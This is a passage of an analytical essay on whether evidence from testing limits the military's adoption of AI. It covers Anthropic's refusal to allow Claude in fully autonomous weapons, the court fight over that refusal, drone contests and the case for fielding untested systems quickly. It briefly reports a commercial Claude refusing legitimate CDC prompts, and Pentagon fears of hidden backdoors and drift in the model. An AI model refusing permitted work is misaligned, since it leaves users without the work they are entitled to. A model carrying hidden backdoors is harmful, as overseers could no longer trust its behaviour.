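| Strong evidence | The F-16's ground-collision system | No clear public case |
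| Weak or unfavourable evidence | Patriot among friendly aircraft in 2003; Lavender, on the officers' account; Claude's target lists in the Iran campaign | Claude in fully autonomous weapons; Scout AI's strike agents |

The top-left and bottom-right cells fit the claim. In all three cases in the bottom-left cell, someone with authority went ahead with an unproven system, which counts against the idea that rules or reluctance keep such systems out. Patriot and, if the officers are right, Lavender fit the other possibility, that forces use such systems, which then fail. Outsiders can't tell whether the Iran campaign also fits, because the number of mistakes is not public.

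A case in the top-right cell would show that something other than a lack of evidence kept the system out of use. The F-16 system may once have belonged there, since pilots helped to set its timing in 1995 but it entered service only in 2014. But collecting the evidence must have taken some of those 19 years.

The number of cases in each cell means little, because journalists eventually hear about a weapon in use, while a weapon that officials turned down usually stays secret. No refusal under Directive 3000.09 appears to be public, so the bottom-right cell could be missing many cases.

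A system in that cell supports the claim only if it went unused because evidence was missing. The system built by Scout AI, an American start-up, is a doubtful example. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, describes a demonstration in California in which a large AI model planned a mission and delegated it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and several drones. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, and one of them found an unarmed truck and blew it up without anyone intervening. The demonstration is weak evidence of reliability, because at 95 per cent confidence one success rules out only a failure rate above 95 per cent. But the company expected to need at least another year of development, so the system was unfinished and nobody had yet had to decide whether to approve it.

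### What Anthropic refused, and why

Anthropic's refusal to allow Claude in fully autonomous weapons is much better documented, because it ended in court. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense had always prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, while they were discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

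Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence and did not object to them in principle. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but that the department had not accepted. In an earlier email to officials, he had explained that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail.

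Besides citing reliability, Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Its objection to mass surveillance was largely about democracy and outdated law.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said the department had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it. Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

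Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the department six months to phase them out. Hegseth wrote that the military must have "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose and accused the company of trying to seize a veto over operations. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, called Amodei a liar with a "God complex", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

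There are better arguments for the department's position than its insults. Permission for all lawful uses would not by itself put Claude in a weapon, because the department would still have to follow its own rules on testing and senior review. Its officials also know more about a mission than a software company does, and they are responsible for the result. The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had once said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A crew with a minute to decide would not have time to call. But the judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its terms of use, which it had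 no technical means of enforcing.

The two sides argued mainly about who should decide. Hegseth did not claim that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and Amodei's statement gives no error rates to show that it wasn't. Amodei's objection also differs from the claim that assurance limits military AI. As defined earlier, E is the most authority the evidence supports, and T is the most the system could handle well. If Amodei was right that Claude was not reliable enough, T was low, so the technology was the limit and more testing would have confirmed the restriction. Assurance would be the limit only if Claude could do the job but nobody could show it.

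The refusal may also have caused the armed forces little difficulty at the time. Amodei wrote that, as far as the company knew, neither exception had slowed military adoption of its models.

### The courts and the black box

After deciding to exclude Anthropic, the department explained the decision in terms of assurance. In a four-page memo, Michael warned that Claude could "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that the department would be operating a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

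Lin found almost nothing in the record to support these warnings. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it to alter it or shut it down. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it. They compare its answers to realistic prompts with human answers and a baseline. The record contained no explanation of why such tests would miss drift or hidden biases. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only remaining difference was the government's distrust of Anthropic. Yet on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael was still negotiating a contract with Amodei and wrote that "we are very close here".

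According to Lawfare, the government argues that undisclosed guardrails in Anthropic's products could endanger troops and civilians. This concern deserves more weight than its others, because models do sometimes refuse legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. Testers should treat a refusal in the middle of an operation as a failure like any other and look for it in every supplier's models.

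On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. She also found the designation arbitrary, though she accepted that the department may choose whichever supplier it likes. A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law. It held, by two votes to one, that Anthropic had "manipulated" its product, as that law uses the term, by training restrictions into it, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority thought the company's motives were irrelevant, but Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered only subversive or deceptive conduct.

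At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both later voted for the government, though their descriptions would apply equally to the models that replaced Claude.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026) expected the court to grant it in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*. Meanwhile, the department may keep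 Claude out of its supply chain.

In this case the supplier held the system back, not an approving authority or an operator. A supplier's refusal is a weak limit on armed forces that can buy from someone else. By May the department had eight suppliers of frontier models on its most secret networks. It is not publicly known whether any of their models now controls an autonomous weapon.

### The case for speed

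In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, Hegseth said that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, in which the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ. (In the AI industry, alignment means making a model act as people intend.) GovCIO quotes Michael as saying, "Speed defines victory in the AI era".

There are good arguments for fielding a system before the evidence for it is complete. A drone that is still being tested when a battle is fought can't save anyone in it. An imperfect system may be better than what soldiers have now, such as a tired analyst or a patrol on foot. Evidence goes out of date while testers collect it, because the enemy changes its decoys, and some faults appear only in real use. Units also need months of practice with new equipment, so an army that waits for complete evidence will have to start practising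 during the war.

The argument can be put in numbers. Suppose an army at war has a new drone that will save 30 soldiers a month if it works, and thorough testing would take four months. If the drone has a serious hidden fault, it will cost 200 lives before the army withdraws it. Let q be the probability of such a fault, and assume that testing would find it. Waiting costs 120 lives if the drone is sound, so the army should test first only if

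200q > 120(1 − q),

which means that q must be above 37.5 per cent. A commander who puts the chance of a serious fault at one in five should field the drone now.

The same calculation supports paying for more testers. If they could finish in a month, only 30 lives would be lost by waiting, and testing would be worthwhile whenever q was above 13 per cent. The case for testing is even stronger in peacetime, because a delay then leads to deaths only if war begins before the tests end, whereas an undiscovered fault can do harm whenever war begins.

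The weak point is q, the probability of a fault. The army estimates it mainly by testing, and the people who want the drone will tend to guess low. The figure of 200 lives is also a guess, and an army may leave out civilians it never learns it has killed.

The army could use the drone immediately for reconnaissance, or in open country away from civilians, and keep testing it for more dangerous missions.

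### Project Agincourt

Hegseth's latest plan for autonomous systems still relies on evidence. On 30 September he created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October, quoted by MeriTalk, that "evidence will decide outcomes". The military will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to cut, and no system will be "declared ready on paper".

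This is a serious answer to the complaint that testing produces documents instead of useful weapons. It brings soldiers and developers together early, as GAO has recommended. A commander who has used a drone in a hard exercise also knows things about it that aren't in any file. The leaders also wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", according to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*.

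The quality of the evidence will depend on what the contests measure. The nearest existing model is the department's Drone Dominance Program, which buys cheap attack drones through competitions called Gauntlets. In the first, drones had to find stationary targets up to ten kilometres away, without jamming, and another stationary target in an urban setting, according to Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions*. A night strike was optional and did not affect the ranking. The winner, a British company with a Ukrainian drone, scored 99.3. Its drone trailed a fibre-optic cable, which resists jamming, so the long-distance mission did not test its main advantage. The score also does not show how the drone would handle moving targets, decoys or civilian vehicles.

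The second Gauntlet raises doubts about whether contests and combat favour the same drones. Four entrants had direct ties to Ukrainian manufacturers, and none reached the top five in either category, according to TechRadar's *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO*. One of the four had won an order in the first round. The first round's British winner, again with a Ukrainian partner, came fourth in one category. American drones may have improved, or the Ukrainian firms may not have sent their best, but the contest may also have rewarded something that matters less at the front. West and Strasiser will need a rule for drones that do well in contests but badly in combat, or the reverse.

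Judging a contest only by hits can also mean choosing the weapon that is more dangerous to civilians. Suppose drone A hits 90 per cent of its targets and attacks one in 20 of the buses it passes, while drone B hits 85 per cent and attacks one bus in 1,000. Drone A wins unless the organisers put buses on the range and subtract points for attacking them. They would also need many bus encounters, because in only 20, drone A would have more than a one-in-three chance of attacking no buses.

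Combat records have the same gap, because an army often doesn't learn which of its attacks were mistaken. An autonomous weapon would also need approval before it could have a combat record. Directive 3000.09 does not count exercises as fielding but presumably counts combat, so the Defense Department would first have to complete the senior reviews, waive them or change the rule.

According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one joint task force is expected to handle the project's operational testing, training and deployment. This should make faults quicker to correct, but the people who judge whether a drone is ready will work beside those who have promised to deploy it. The people judging readiness may have little time, since the Army has already ordered faster fielding of autonomous weapons and combat vehicles by the 2028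 fiscal year. West and Strasiser's letter gives no start date for operational testing.

### Do operators bypass tools they have not seen tested?

One reply to Hegseth is that rushed testing leads operators to bypass a model, as Kane and Chaudhry argue. If they are right, saving 30 days on testing could mean losing months of use.

They give no data for this, and evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The special operators in Somalia who disconnected Project Maven's early software later found uses for it, which suggests early rejection need not be permanent. The "extensively tested" label swayed the West Point cadets but had little effect on the comparison group, so test evidence can affect trust, at least among future officers.

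GenAI.mil, however, has about 1.7 million users despite the lack of standard safety benchmarks, which counts against the argument. Most users probably risk little by trying it, since they can easily discard a badly drafted letter. But the officer who described repeatedly pressing "accept" was working on targets, where the risk is greater. When nobody knows a tool's weaknesses, some users may trust it too little and others too much, and the number of users doesn't show which is happening.

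The army could test the argument by giving the same model to 40 headquarters and giving 20 of them, chosen at random, a tested list of the tasks at which the model fails. After three months, it could compare how often each group used the model and how often each accepted a wrong answer that testers had planted. If Kane and Chaudhry are right, the headquarters with the list should use the model more for the tasks it does well.

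### Safety thresholds and the duty to test

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West object to the idea of a race itself in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They start from risk thresholds, the levels of risk that a society has agreed to accept. Engineers developed such thresholds for nuclear systems during the Cold War, and now judge other safety-critical and defence systems in similar ways. No comparable agreement exists for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have decided for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and have used talk of an arms race to justify accepting more. In the process, these groups have replaced established engineering terms and methods with vaguer ones. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that this weakens national security, because the military comes to depend on systems that would fail the usual checks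 and that an enemy might exploit.

Hegseth's phrase "imperfect alignment" is a good example of the vagueness they describe. An engineer could ask whether a failure rate of one in 1,000 is acceptable, but nobody can compare "imperfect" with a threshold. The Anthropic dispute fits their account less well, because the AI company wanted a stricter limit than the defence ministry did.

Khlaaf and Myers West want foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many AI products are built, to meet the same assurance standards as other defence systems. Their opponents can reply that this would rule out many useful systems, because testing cannot show that a learned component meets the strictest of those standards. Khlaaf and Myers West could accept that consequence for a model that controls weapons. It is harder to determine whether lower thresholds have made armed forces less secure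 overall, because no public record allows a comparison of the losses from faulty or hacked AI with the losses from delaying its use.

Mitt Regan and Jovana Davidovic make a similar demand on ethical grounds. Just war theory has traditionally covered when a state may go to war and how it may fight. In *Just Preparation for War and AI-Enabled Weapons* (2023), they apply further principles on how a state may prepare for war. They argue that a state developing AI-enabled weapons must rigorously test each weapon's safety and reliability, and review whether the weapon can comply with international law, before deploying it. They argue that the state must also develop such weapons in ways that make other states less likely to feel threatened and rush out their own without enough testing.

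If testing is a duty to the people a faulty drone might kill, an army cannot simply weigh their deaths against the 30 soldiers a month that using the drone might save. A duty that applies during preparation also weakens the argument from urgency, because an army that neglected testing during ten years of peace is partly to blame for having no time to test in war. But a state also has a duty to defend its citizens, and the two duties conflict if an invasion has begun and the untested drone is the only defence. Ukraine came close to that position in 2022. The word "rigorous" is also no more exact in ethics than "sufficient" is in the American directive.

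### Whether rivals face the same limit

Dahm feared in 2010 that adversaries would gain an advantage by skipping certification. Chinese experts' writing suggests that they worry about some of the same problems. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The experts he read thought technical problems could keep China's armed forces from benefiting from AI. They worried about data, networks and sensors, and about whether commanders could trust the systems.

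These articles show that the problem also arises outside democracies with strict procurement rules. Chinese neural networks lack a line-by-line specification too, and China has less recent combat data to draw on than the United States, Russia or Ukraine. But journal authors do not decide what their army fields, and some may stress problems to win research money. American experts published similar warnings for years while US forces put Maven into use. The articles are therefore little evidence of whether China would hold back a weapon because it lacked assurance.

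Even if China did field untested weapons, it would gain an advantage only if they worked. Suppose each side has ten new systems, of which six are sound. Fielding all ten at once gives a side six useful systems early, along with four that may fail in battle or hit its own troops. Testing first delays the six but keeps the other four out of use. The better choice depends on how long testing takes and how much harm the bad systems do, as in the single-drone example. A country whose rival skips testing therefore has good reason to test faster, but little reason to stop.

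### Other causes of slow adoption

Many systems arrive late for reasons unrelated to assurance. The first Gauntlet, in March 2026, led to orders from 11 companies, and by mid-August only three had completed their deliveries, according to TechRadar. The department had accepted the evidence for all 11 products, so production, parts or contracts presumably delayed the other eight.

Procurement is slow for weapons of all kinds. GAO's 12-year average covers many with little or no AI, so the difficulty of testing neural networks can't explain most of the delay. Hegseth blamed data sharing, contracting and network approvals as well as testing, and said the department needed more computing power, as Air University reports. Kane and Chaudhry add shortages of trained staff and legal capacity, and expect AI to stay confined to a few early-adopter offices until the department deals with these problems.

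Often only the most restrictive of these causes limits use. Suppose the army's factory can supply 400 drones a month, its schools can train crews for 250, and its approvals cover missions for 600. The army can then use 250 new drones a month. Better evidence and wider approval wouldn't raise that number, but training crews for 100 more drones would raise it to 350. If the approvals covered missions for only 50, evidence would be the limit and extra crews would sit idle.

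Some of these causes also make assurance harder. An army that lacks labelled pictures to train a neural network needs the same kind of pictures to test it. A supplier that keeps its data secret makes the system harder to adapt and to check. A unit without a good data connection can neither receive a new model nor send back a record of the old one's mistakes.

The American changes of 2026 offer a rough test of whether testing requirements delay military AI. In January the Barrier Removal Board gained the power to waive most of those requirements. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department nevertheless missed its July deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority AI projects. This counts somewhat against the idea that testing requirements were holding those projects back, but six months is a short time, and nobody outside the department knows which requirements the board waived. The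 board could also waive rules on contracts and hiring, so faster progress would not have shown that testing had been the obstacle either.

The department could learn much more by recording what each late project was waiting for, such as a test result, a contract, a network connection or a trained crew. No such record appears to be public, and by mid-August the department had not commented on the status of the projects that missed the July deadline.
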